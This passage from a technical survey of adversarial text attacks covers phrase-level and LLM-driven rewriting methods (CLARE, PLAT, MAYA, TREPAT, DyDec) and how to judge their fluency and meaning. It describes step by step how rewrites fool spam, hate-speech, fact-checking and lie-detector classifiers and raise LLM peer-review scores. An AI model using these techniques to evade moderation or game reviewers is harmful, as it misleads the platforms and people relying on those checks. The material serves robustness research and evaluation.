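In one news item, Sprint was discussing a network that "the chipmaker" Qualcomm was building to deliver live television to mobile phones. CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", which is correct, and changed "live" to "cable", which makes little sense for phones. The classifier's prediction changed from science and technology to business.

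Li and colleagues tested each action separately against a BERT classifier on 1,000 AG News items. They also removed the language model's probability threshold from the full attack.

| Version of CLARE | Success | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammatical errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
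| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| All three, no probability threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Merging is the weakest action when used alone, partly because it applies only to noun phrases, but it adds the fewest errors and keeps the text most similar to the original. Combining the actions succeeds more often than any single action and changes fewer words. The probability threshold lowers the success rate by 16.6 points, but it roughly halves the perplexity and prevents about three quarters of the added errors.

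Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare CLARE with TextFooler on 300 news items that both attacks had altered successfully. The crowdworkers judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%. They preferred CLARE's fluency and grammar in 42.5% of responses and TextFooler's in 8.9%. The topic labels they chose matched the official ones at similar rates, 68.0% for CLARE and 70.1% for TextFooler. Their labels matched for only 71% of the unaltered items, because topics such as business and technology overlap, so this test could hardly detect a change of label.

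### Paraphrasing phrases out of context

Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, went further with MAYA, which can replace a phrase of any length. A parser divides the sentence into nested phrases. Paraphrasing models then rewrite each phrase, for example by translating it into another language and back, while the rest of the sentence stays the same. MAYA rejects a paraphrase if the grammar checker LanguageTool finds more errors than in the original, and gives priority to the one that a sentence encoder rates as closest in meaning to the original. It also replaces single words with candidates from BERT.

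MAYA's paraphrasing model receives only the phrase, so its replacement may not fit the rest of the sentence. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review in which the quality of the food "has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA changed this to "has really last year was a big one for the fall", putting a full clause where the sentence needed the rest of a verb phrase.

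Phrase replacement also accounts for only part of MAYA's success. On film-review sentences averaging 21 words, with BERT as the victim, MAYA succeeded on 51.9% when it could change only phrases. BERT-Attack, which changes only single words, succeeded on 90.4%, and the full version of MAYA on 98.8%. The phrase-only texts were more predictable, with a perplexity of 382 compared with 687 for BERT-Attack. Short sentences may have too few phrases to give the attack much choice.

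### How PLAT fills a blank with a phrase

Lei and colleagues designed their own attack, PLAT, to replace phrases with the surrounding text in view. It works as follows:

1. A parser finds the phrases in the text, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. PLAT excludes those with more than four levels of structure, which limits their length.
2. It masks each phrase in turn and records how far the victim's confidence in the correct label falls. It attacks the phrases in order, starting with the largest fall.
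3. It replaces the phrase with a single blank. BART, a language model that learned to restore missing passages, fills the blank with a phrase of any length up to three tokens longer than the original. PLAT samples 5,000 fillings.
4. It removes fillings that fit another class better than the original one.
5. It keeps the remaining filling that most lowers the victim's confidence. If the label has not changed, it moves on to the next phrase that doesn't overlap with an earlier one, up to a limit of 11.

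Sampling more fillings per phrase greatly raises the success rate. On Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time with 10 fillings per phrase, 92.2% with 100 and 98.4% with 5,000. It also made smaller edits when it had more fillings to choose from, because it was more likely to find one that did enough damage. The drawback is that PLAT took about 160 minutes to produce 100 examples on one graphics card.

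### The filter that protects the label

A sentence encoder often accepts a word with the opposite meaning. PLAT doesn't use one, and instead asks whether a filling is more typical of the original class or of another. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a masked language model on the texts of each class, with a marker for the class in front. The model hides each token of a filling in turn and gives its probability from the other tokens around it:

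likelihood of a filling in a class = product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the surrounding text and the class

likelihood ratio = likelihood in the original class ÷ highest likelihood in any other class

PLAT keeps a filling if the ratio is at least 1. Suppose a positive review says "The soup was really good", and BART proposes three fillings for "really good". The numbers in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

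| Filling | Likelihood in positive reviews | Likelihood in negative reviews | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quite tasty | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 4 | Keep |
| rather bland | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 | 0.05 | Remove |
| very cheap | 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 | 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003 | 2 | Keep |

A longer filling has a lower likelihood under both classes because the product has more factors, so the ratio doesn't automatically penalize length. A clumsy phrase can also be more typical of one class than of another, so the ratio can be high even when the text isn't fluent, and PLAT relies on BART for fluency.

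The formula doesn't include the original phrase, so the filter can preserve the label while the meaning changes. In this example, "very cheap" passes because positive reviews mention low prices more often than negative ones do, although the review now praises the price instead of the taste. If "cheap" lowers the victim model's confidence more than "tasty" does, PLAT will choose it.

Lei and colleagues tested the filter indirectly by training sentiment classifiers only on PLAT's adversarial examples, with their original labels. The classifier trained on examples generated with the filter reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary reviews, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on examples generated without it. This suggests that the filter removes some wrongly labelled texts, but the difference is small, and people did not rate examples generated without the filter.

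### PLAT compared with TextFooler, CLARE and MAYA

The table gives results for BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Edit distance is the number of word edits needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The original texts had a perplexity of 51.5 on Yelp and 62.8 on AG News.

| Data and attack | Success | Edit distance | Perplexity | Added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
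| Yelp, TextFooler | 94.5% | 0.11 | 101.1 | 0.73 |
| Yelp, CLARE | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 0.08 |
| Yelp, MAYA | 97.0% | 0.43 | 78.9 | 5.23 |
| Yelp, PLAT | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 65.5% | 0.29 | 339.0 | 1.43 |
| AG News, CLARE | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 | −0.03 |
| AG News, MAYA | 94.2% | 0.64 | 168.6 | 4.30 |
| AG News, PLAT | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 | 0.58 |

PLAT has the highest success rate and the lowest perplexity on both datasets. But CLARE adds fewer errors, so the two measures of text quality rank the attacks differently. CLARE also changes much less of the text, so part of PLAT's lead on AG News comes from larger edits.

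The Yelp success rates are too close to rank the attacks. PLAT leads CLARE by one point there, and an attack's success rate can differ by about 10 points between evaluations. In the earlier evaluation by Li and colleagues, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of AG News texts and TextFooler on 56.1%, also with a BERT classifier as the victim. When Lei and colleagues ran the published code, CLARE scored 11 points lower and TextFooler 9 points higher. PLAT's 28-point lead over CLARE on AG News is much larger than these differences.

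Reports on MAYA's grammar conflict. Chen and colleagues, attacking BERT, found 15% fewer errors in MAYA's AG News texts than in the originals, while Lei and colleagues found an extra 4.3 errors per text. Lei and colleagues also write that MAYA places no restrictions on its phrases, although its published method includes grammar and similarity checks. MAYA's success rate is nearly the same in both evaluations, so the attack itself probably ran as intended. Missing capital letters may explain some of the gap, since MAYA's texts in Lei and colleagues' evaluation include "jupiter's" and "clinton administration's", and a grammar checker may count each missing capital as an error.

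To compare phrases with single words, Lei and colleagues replaced BART's phrases in PLAT with TextFooler's word replacements. On Yelp, perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8 and added errors from 0.33 to 0.68, while edit distance fell from 0.17 to 0.09. TextFooler finds its words using word vectors, whereas BART uses the context to generate phrases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

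### What readers thought of the replaced phrases

Sixty volunteers judged 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews from each of PLAT, CLARE and MAYA, checking whether any change reversed the sentiment of the part it altered. They found no reversal in 77.1% of PLAT's examples, 49.8% of CLARE's and 53.5% of MAYA's. These figures are not the share of reviews that would keep their overall label. For example, CLARE changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place" in a review that went on to praise the burgers and the owner, which counts as a reversal even if a reader would still call the whole review positive.

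PLAT and CLARE were about equal on fluency and grammar, with 33.1% of judgements favouring PLAT and 34.6% favouring CLARE. PLAT did better than MAYA, by 45% to 26%. But all three attacks usually changed the meaning. Volunteers thought PLAT had preserved it in 39.8% of its examples and CLARE in 33.3%.

PLAT's printed examples show how a text can keep its label without keeping its meaning.

| Original | PLAT's version | Effect |
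|---|---|---|
| has really plummeted | has also somewhat plummeted | Still a complaint, but a milder one |
| I love this place | I can't recommend Aptopia enough | Still high praise, with an invented name |
| Excellent food | I had nothing but fun | Still positive, but no longer about food |
| Jet Propulsion Lab | JPL-Caltech STOCKHOLM | Still a science story, with an invented dateline |

The second example shows a real weakness in the classifier. A reader knows that "can't recommend enough" is praise, but the classifier labeled the review negative, perhaps because of "can't". The invented name adds nothing to the test, and an attack that also checked for new names could have removed it.

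### Using a large language model to rewrite the text

Before large language models, attacks that rewrote a whole text had little control over the result. Lei and colleagues also tested StyleAdv, an attack that recasts a text in the style of tweets, poetry, song lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible. On Yelp, StyleAdv had an edit distance of 0.96 and a perplexity of 132.0, more than twice PLAT's. A large language model can instead follow an instruction to rephrase a passage while keeping its meaning.

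Przybyła and colleagues use such a model only as a source of candidates. Their attack, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments and prompts the model to rephrase each one, for example in simpler or more formal language. It compares each rephrasing with the original to extract separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in". A beam search that keeps five versions then combines these changes until the victim model's output changes. The victims were an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, all trained to detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and highly partisan news. TREPAT was normally limited to 50 queries per text, because a real platform would probably block a user who submitted thousands of versions.

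Other attacks rewrite a full message or passage and use the victim's answers to guide the next attempt. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, divide this work among several language models in an attack called DyDec. One model explains the victim's label, another turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, and another follows them to rewrite the text. A separate model scores the result for similarity to the original. The cycle repeats up to eight times and needs only the victim's labels.

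*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses two GPT-4o agents to attack systems that look up evidence before judging a political claim. One agent rewrites the claim, and the other revises its instructions after each failure. The attack uses at most 10 queries per claim.

Paraphrasing attacks can also target models other than classifiers. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, rewrites the abstracts of scientific papers to get better scores from language models that act as peer reviewers. In each of 32 rounds, the attacking model receives its previous paraphrases with their scores and writes eight more.

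*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and the language model Llama 3.3 could rewrite true and invented personal stories to fool a lie detector built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Both the people and the model had up to 10 attempts and received the detector's label and confidence after each one.

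| Attack | Victims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sultana and colleagues, DyDec | GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, judging spam, hate speech, toxic comments and political claims | 47% to 97% success on GPT-4o, 61% to 100% on Llama |
| Bethany and colleagues | Three current fact-checking systems and one older one | 20% to 40% success on the current systems, 97% on the older one |
| Kaneko | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 as reviewers | Average score under one conference's rules rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 out of 10 |
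| Pfründer and colleagues | A ModernBERT lie detector | 90.6% success in making lies look true, 4.2% in making truths look like lies |

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024, so the success rates against them may not hold for current models.

The value of feedback varies with the task. In Kaneko's tests, generating the same number of paraphrases without using the scores raised the average under the same conference's rules only from 4.2 to 4.6, so most of the gain came from feedback. Against current fact-checking systems, Bethany and colleagues found that the rewriting agent alone succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims, and revising its instructions added 4 to 10 percentage points. Word-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims, but they needed confidence scores that the systems did not provide, so they had to search on a substitute classifier.

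An average over labels can be misleading, as the lie detector shows. People fooled it about equally often with lies (52.7%) and truths (52.2%), while Llama 3.3 was very good at making lies pass as truths but almost useless at making truths pass as lies. Based on an analysis of the wording, Pfründer and colleagues suggest that people target the cues of deception, whereas the language model makes general changes that make a story seem truthful, whatever its instructions. A tester who used only Llama's rewrites of true stories would conclude that paraphrasing hardly affects the detector.

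### Fluent text with a different meaning

A bad word swap often leaves a grammatical error or an odd phrase that a reader can notice, but a large language model can drop a fact, add one or weaken a claim and still produce a well-formed sentence. A limit on perplexity doesn't catch these changes. The political claims that Bethany and colleagues attacked had an average perplexity of 207, while the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111, depending on the target. An upper limit based on the originals would therefore accept a typical rewrite even if its meaning had changed.

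In Kaneko's human evaluation, three doctoral students rated 64 abstracts from 0 to 2 for naturalness and, separately, for meaning. PAIR, one of the attacks compared, refines its text with a language model but has no constraint on meaning. Its average scores from the three raters ranged from 1.4 to 1.6 for naturalness, close to those of ordinary paraphrases, but only from 0.5 to 0.7 for meaning.

Kaneko's attack scored 1.7 to 1.8 for meaning and 1.6 to 1.8 for naturalness. It rejects any paraphrase whose BERTScore similarity is below 0.85 or whose perplexity is more than 1.2 times the original's. These results show that a guided rewrite can preserve meaning, but it's unclear how much the similarity limit contributes, because the attack also prompts for a paraphrase in every round and PAIR was designed for a different purpose.

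An automatic check on meaning can miss large changes. Sultana and colleagues inspected their outputs by hand and found several kinds:

- Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive.
- Spam messages lost their links, phone numbers and email addresses.
- Some false news claims gained invented scenarios, yet still received high similarity scores.
- Many spam texts from a simpler version of the attack contained only fragments of the original, but Llama rated them as similar.

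In some of these cases, the victim model may have classified the text correctly. If a rewrite removes the insult from a toxic comment, "not toxic" is the correct label. A spam message without a link or phone number may still be spam, but it no longer does what the sender wanted.

Hedging creates a similar problem for fact-checking. Bethany and colleagues found that successful rewrites used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". In an invented example, "The mayor closed two hospitals" could become "The mayor reportedly might have closed two hospitals". If the mayor closed none but newspapers had reported the possibility, the original is false and the rewrite could be true. A system that changes its verdict from false to true may have classified both sentences correctly.

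Their attack requires each rewrite to meet two similarity thresholds. GPT-4o must also judge that the core claim is unchanged, and a smaller model checks grammar and readability. Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but no one rated the attack's rewrites, so the share of its successes that changed the claim is unknown.

Pfründer and colleagues asked a separate group of 349 raters to check the rewritten stories. The raters saw a three-sentence summary of the original story and judged whether a version followed realistically from it. The model's rewrites scored as well as the originals. Those written by people scored worse, so the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated ones. This is a loose test of meaning, since a rewrite can change many details without contradicting a short summary. Preserving meaning matters more here than in sentiment analysis,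 because a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a story is true. The original label remains correct only if the rewrite still describes the same events.

Small changes are easier to check than a complete rewrite. TREPAT keeps a list of the phrases it replaced, so a reader can compare them one by one. Przybyła and colleagues showed two linguists the original text beside one version from TREPAT and one from the strongest competing attack. The changes were highlighted, but the linguists weren't told which method had produced which version. They judged meaning and naturalness separately, so a fluent version that had changed the meaning could win only on naturalness.

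## Checking fluency and meaning by machine and by people

The checks inside an attack have to be fast because a search may run them thousands of times. A tester who judges the finished examples can use slower checks, including review by human readers. The tester's checks should differ from the attack's own constraints, since every finished example has already passed those.

### Perplexity as a quality score

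Papers often report the average perplexity of their adversarial examples as a measure of quality. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, warn against using it to judge whether a change is noticeable. They scored three sentences with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
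| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

With a perplexity limit of 500, the second sentence would pass even though it reverses the meaning of the first, and the third would fail even though any reader would understand it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues stand to gain from this point, because their own attack, Charmer, misspells words. But the first two sentences contain no misspelling, and they show that perplexity measures even fluency imperfectly. They are equally good English, yet the second has a perplexity 74% higher because GPT-2 assigns "bad" a lower probability than "good" after "This film is".

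Rare words also raise perplexity. If an attack replaces "tasty" with "delectable", perplexity will probably rise more than if it uses "bad". Ranking attacks by perplexity therefore favours those that choose common words, even if they change the meaning.

The type and length of the text also matter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several attacks on BERT classifiers and scored the results with GPT-2.

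| Attack | What it changes | Perplexity, film-review sentences | Perplexity, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words | 351 | 78 |
| TextFooler | Words | 539 | 334 |
| Charmer | Characters | 569 | 161 |

Charmer and TextFooler have similar perplexity on the short review sentences, but on the longer news items Charmer's is less than half of TextFooler's. Charmer edited fewer than four characters per news item on average, compared with 53 for TextFooler, so most of each item was still ordinary text. A reader would still notice the "SeZond" in a headline such as "SeZond Private Team Sets LaunchDate".

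Averages can also hide a few extreme scores. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) rephrases questions to make language models give answers that a supplied document does not support. On one dataset, the same attack produced questions with an average perplexity of 549 with one victim model and 13,379 with another. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a handful of very unlikely questions could produce it.

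A tester can avoid several of these problems by scoring each altered text and its original with the same model, dividing the altered text's score by the original's, and reporting the median ratio. The ratio is most useful for choosing which examples to read first, since a high value often indicates an error, but a low value doesn't show that the text is good.

Perplexity is least informative for an attack that optimized it. GBDA and TextGrad, a later gradient-based attack, both optimize perplexity and had the two lowest scores on the film-review sentences, 296 and 335. Such scores can mislead. The two-phase translation texts of Kalikman and colleagues matched the originals on perplexity but read badly. Scoring with a different language model helps, but models trained on similar text probably make some of the same errors.

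### Second-order adversarial examples

A similarity score is meant to measure whether a text kept its meaning, separately from whether it is fluent. If an edit changes the meaning but the similarity model still rates the two texts as similar, the edited text is a second-order adversarial example, and the attack can count the victim model's correct answer as an error.

Morris gives an example from a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the second-order attack changed the first sentence to "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly switched its answer to "contradiction". USE gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would have counted the change as a success.

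To measure how often this can happen, Morris ran two attacks at each of a range of similarity thresholds:

- The first-order attack replaced words with WordNet synonyms. It succeeded if the classifier changed its answer and the similarity stayed above the threshold.
- The second-order attack replaced words with WordNet antonyms and ignored the classifier. It succeeded if it changed at least three words and the similarity still stayed above the threshold.

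A useful similarity model has thresholds at which the first attack often succeeds and the second rarely does. Morris plotted one success rate against the other and summarized the curve in a score called ACCS:

ACCS = area under the curve ÷ (highest first-order success rate × highest second-order success rate)

If the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, the score is 0.5. The best possible score is 1, and a model that can't separate the two kinds of text scores 0. Morris compared USE with BERTScore on 100 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives the range over three classifiers.

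| Data | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Film-review phrases (SST-2) | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Film-review sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scored higher in all nine comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.001. First-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones at any given point, and Morris concludes that most examples from published attacks are probably real errors by the victim model.

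That conclusion is less certain than the ranking. The second-order attack needed three words with antonyms, and many words, such as "film", have none, so it may have failed because it had too few candidates. The first-order attack also counted every synonym swap that passed its constraints as valid, but Chiang and Lee found that such constraints miss many bad replacements.

Morris also tested how well each score separates texts with the same meaning from texts with different meanings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

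| Pairs of texts | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| Pairs that share most of their words (PAWS) | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

Adversarial examples resemble the last two sets, on which BERTScore and USE both did much worse than on ordinary questions. BERTScore did better than USE on these sets, the reverse of the first experiment. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words, while USE is better at judging larger changes.

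A tester can check a similarity threshold by replacing words with their antonyms in a few hundred unaltered texts and counting how many of the results pass. If most do, the threshold can still filter out texts unrelated to the original, but passing it doesn't show that a text kept its meaning.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-level attacks on readers. By their count, the papers that introduced seven of these attacks had used two to six human raters each, and the other two had used none.

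The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film and service reviews as positive or negative. All texts had at most 50 words. Of the 378 participants, 200 came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest from university networks and social media. Dyrmishi and colleagues told them that a program had altered some texts by replacing words, but not that it had looked for synonyms. The questionnaire had three parts:

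1. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and without the originals. They chose the sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was and said whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four other altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each and tried to pick them out.
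3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals. They said whether the changes added grammatical errors and whether they preserved the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

The table shows the main results. FGA is the faster variant of the genetic attack, and IGA is a related attack. The Kuleshov attack limits the log-probability of the whole text.

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Changes added errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
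|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
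| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |

CLARE and BAE, which take their candidates from masked language models, added the fewest errors. But readers gave their texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. With TextFooler, readers usually recognized the sentiment but reported added errors in half of the texts. A tester who checked only grammar would therefore rank CLARE first, even though its texts kept the original label least often.

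The unaltered texts provide a baseline for these figures. Participants disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of them, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts. Readers also suspected a computer's involvement in about a fifth of the unaltered texts.

The altered words were easier to find than chance would predict, but far from obvious. Participants who knew the number of changes picked out 52.4% of the altered words. Random guessing would have found about a quarter, because the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in these texts, by the study's own counts.

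Readers suspected a computer in 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but in only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The grammar checker LanguageTool again flagged too few texts, finding errors in 17.7% of the altered ones.

Native speakers reported added errors in 45.0% of texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited English, but both groups gave the original label about equally often. Testers can therefore include people with limited English when checking labels, but they need fluent readers to check grammar.

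The study probably makes the attacks look worse than they are in ordinary use. Dyrmishi and colleagues picked texts evenly across all levels of change, up to 40% of the words, whereas many attacks on long reviews change less than 10%. More changes made readers more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but did not measurably affect whether readers gave the original label. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words, so their better scores for meaning may partly come from changing fewer words.

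### How the wording of a question changes the answer

"The food was good" and "The food was bad" have the same topic and differ in one word, so a reader asked how similar they are could reasonably answer "very". The same reader should answer "no" if asked whether the change preserves the meaning.

No study described here asked the same readers both how much the attacked texts differed from the originals and whether they kept the meaning, but two results show that similar scores can mean different things on different scales. Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers rated the difference for texts from the genetic attack at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, which the researchers called small. If the scale is reversed so that 4 is the best score, the average becomes 2.77. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether FGA, the faster variant, preserved the meaning, and the average was 2.67. That is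 almost the same score, but on this scale 2 means "somehow" and 3 means "almost", so the average reader did not think the meaning had fully survived.

A yes-or-no question can give more favourable results. In *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of attacks on the instructions that people give to language models, five volunteers judged whether 100 altered instructions meant the same as the originals, and they accepted at least 85%. Their yes-or-no answers don't show how many acceptances were borderline. The question's wording is only one possible reason for the difference from Dyrmishi and colleagues' results, because the texts also differed and the *PromptRobust* researchers had tuned their word-level attacks to keep the meaning.

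Readers also need to see the original text to judge whether an attack has changed its meaning. Without the originals, readers gave CLARE's texts an average of 2.88 out of 4 for clarity, one of the highest scores in the study. When they could compare the texts with the originals, they gave CLARE 1.70 for preserving the meaning.

The direction of a question can even confuse the people who analyse the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that a text had no errors. But they report the "yes" answers as if they meant that errors were present, which leads to some strange findings:

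- Readers suspected a computer less often in texts with errors (44.6%) than in texts without them (73.0%).
- CLARE had the most texts with errors but the fewest with added errors.
- Readers reported fewer errors when an attack had changed more words, while LanguageTool found more.

The labels are probably reversed, which would explain all three. If so, the data contradict the paper's conclusion that grammatical errors don't make a text look less natural. The figures for added errors come from a separate question, so a reversal wouldn't affect them.

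A better question about meaning would be "Does the second text mean the same as the first, with nothing added, left out or changed?" Readers who answer "no" should also describe the difference, so that the tester can tell a changed fact from a change of tone.

### Language models as graders

Large language models can answer the same questions much faster than people can. Sharma and colleagues prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to decide whether a rephrased question is equivalent to the original, by testing for entailment in both directions:

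equivalent = the original entails the new text, and the new text entails the original

A test of meaning must check entailment in both directions. "The hotel was clean and quiet" entails "The hotel was clean", so a test in that direction alone would accept a version that had lost a fact. The reverse test would reject this version, because a clean hotel may be noisy.

The judge was too slow and expensive to run on the thousands of candidates that attacks such as GCG generate, so these attacks used a sentence encoder with a threshold during the search. The judge checked only the finished questions.

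To test the judge, Sharma and colleagues had two people apply the same instructions to 150 randomly chosen examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, which Sharma and colleagues take as support for using the judge. Agreement at this level still leaves a fair number of disputed cases. If two raters each accept 80% of texts, they would agree on 68% by chance, so a kappa of 0.69 means they disagree on about one text in ten.

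*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) used a Qwen3.5 model to score the grammar and meaning of 100 ordinary generated texts, not adversarial examples. With a pass mark of 9, the model's pass-or-fail decisions matched human labels 80.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 and the Qwen model agreed only 73.4% of the time with the same pass mark, so the choice of grader can change which texts pass.

How well a language model agrees with human raters also depends on what they are judging. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports sufficient agreement on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instruction. In 176 cases, the model rated the text as strongly related to the instruction, while people rated the relation as weak. For example, one text defined the word "belief" when the instruction was "Explain a belief". A tester can reduce such disagreements by including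 borderline cases and their correct verdicts in the model's prompt.

Some papers use a language model to grade fluency without reporting any comparison with people. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the retrieval step of systems that look up documents to answer a question. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 32 examples per attack from 1 to 5. SentAttack scored 3.77 and an older attack, MCARA, scored 3.81. MCARA also had the lower perplexity, at 58.1 compared with 61.3, but grammar checkers found 138 errors in its texts and 127 in SentAttack's. With only 32 texts each, these differences are too small to show which attack produces better writing. SentAttack also joins a second document to the one the attacker wants retrieved, and a fluency rating doesn't measure how much this changes the content.

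An attack can exploit a language-model grader just as it can any other score. In the version of PAIR that Sharma and colleagues use, one language model rewrites the question, and the search subtracts a large penalty whenever an equivalence judge rejects the result. The search therefore selects for texts that this judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Sultana and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when Llama rated fragments of spam messages as similar to the complete originals. The final grader should be a different model from the one used in the search, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

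### A checking procedure

These steps put the checks in an order that a tester can follow for any word-level or phrase-level attack:

1. **Mix in unaltered texts.** Draw a random sample of about 200 successful examples and add as many unaltered texts of the same kind and length. Do not use the originals of the altered texts, because readers might recognize them. Readers should not know which texts are which.
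2. **Check the label.** Show each text alone to at least three readers and ask for the label that the classifier was supposed to give. Compare their agreement with the official labels on altered and unaltered texts. If readers can't tell the label from the text, as with true and invented stories, rely on the next step.
3. **Check the meaning.** Show each altered text beside its original and ask whether it says the same thing, with nothing added, left out or changed. A language model can make a first pass by testing entailment in both directions, once the tester has compared its verdicts with people's on about 150 examples. These should include some deliberate antonym swaps.
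4. **Check the grammar.** Ask fluent readers whether the changes added errors that the original did not have. A grammar checker can point out errors, but a clean result from one is not enough to pass a text.
5. **Check for suspicion.** Show the texts alone to new readers who have not seen the originals, and ask whether a person wrote each one or a program altered it. Report the difference from the unaltered texts, since readers suspect some of those too. A tester can skip this step if the purpose of the test doesn't require the changes to go unnoticed.
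6. **Count the failed attacks.** Divide the number of valid examples by all the correctly classified texts that the attack tried, including those for which it found nothing.

The last step gives a stricter success rate:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of sampled successes that pass every required check

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 800 of 1,000 texts, and in a sample of 200 of those 800, 90 pass the checks on label, meaning and grammar. The valid success rate is 0.80 × 0.45, or 36%. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 42%.

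The tester has to count the texts that pass every check, because this number can't be calculated from separate averages like those of Dyrmishi and colleagues. If 70% of the texts keep the label and 60% keep the meaning, anywhere from 30% to 60% could do both.

Sharma and colleagues build a similar rule into their success rate, which counts a rewrite that changes the meaning as a failed attack. But their formula for accuracy under attack counts only correct answers to questions that kept their meaning, so an invalid rewrite lowers the victim's score even if the victim answered correctly. Suppose a victim answers 100 questions correctly before the attack. Thirty valid rewrites then cause wrong answers, 20 change the meaning and 50 valid ones have no effect. The success rate is 30%, but the accuracy is 50% instead of the 70% it would be if invalid rewrites counted as failed attacks. A tester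 should therefore report the number of invalid rewrites separately.

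## How much attack success is lost when examples must read naturally

A tester can discard invalid examples after an attack has finished, or tighten the constraints so that the attack produces fewer of them. Tighter constraints also make the attack keep searching when its first candidate is invalid. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints in 2020, and its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets they tested. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that drop is due to robust classifiers rather than weak attacks.

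### How readers rated two leading attacks

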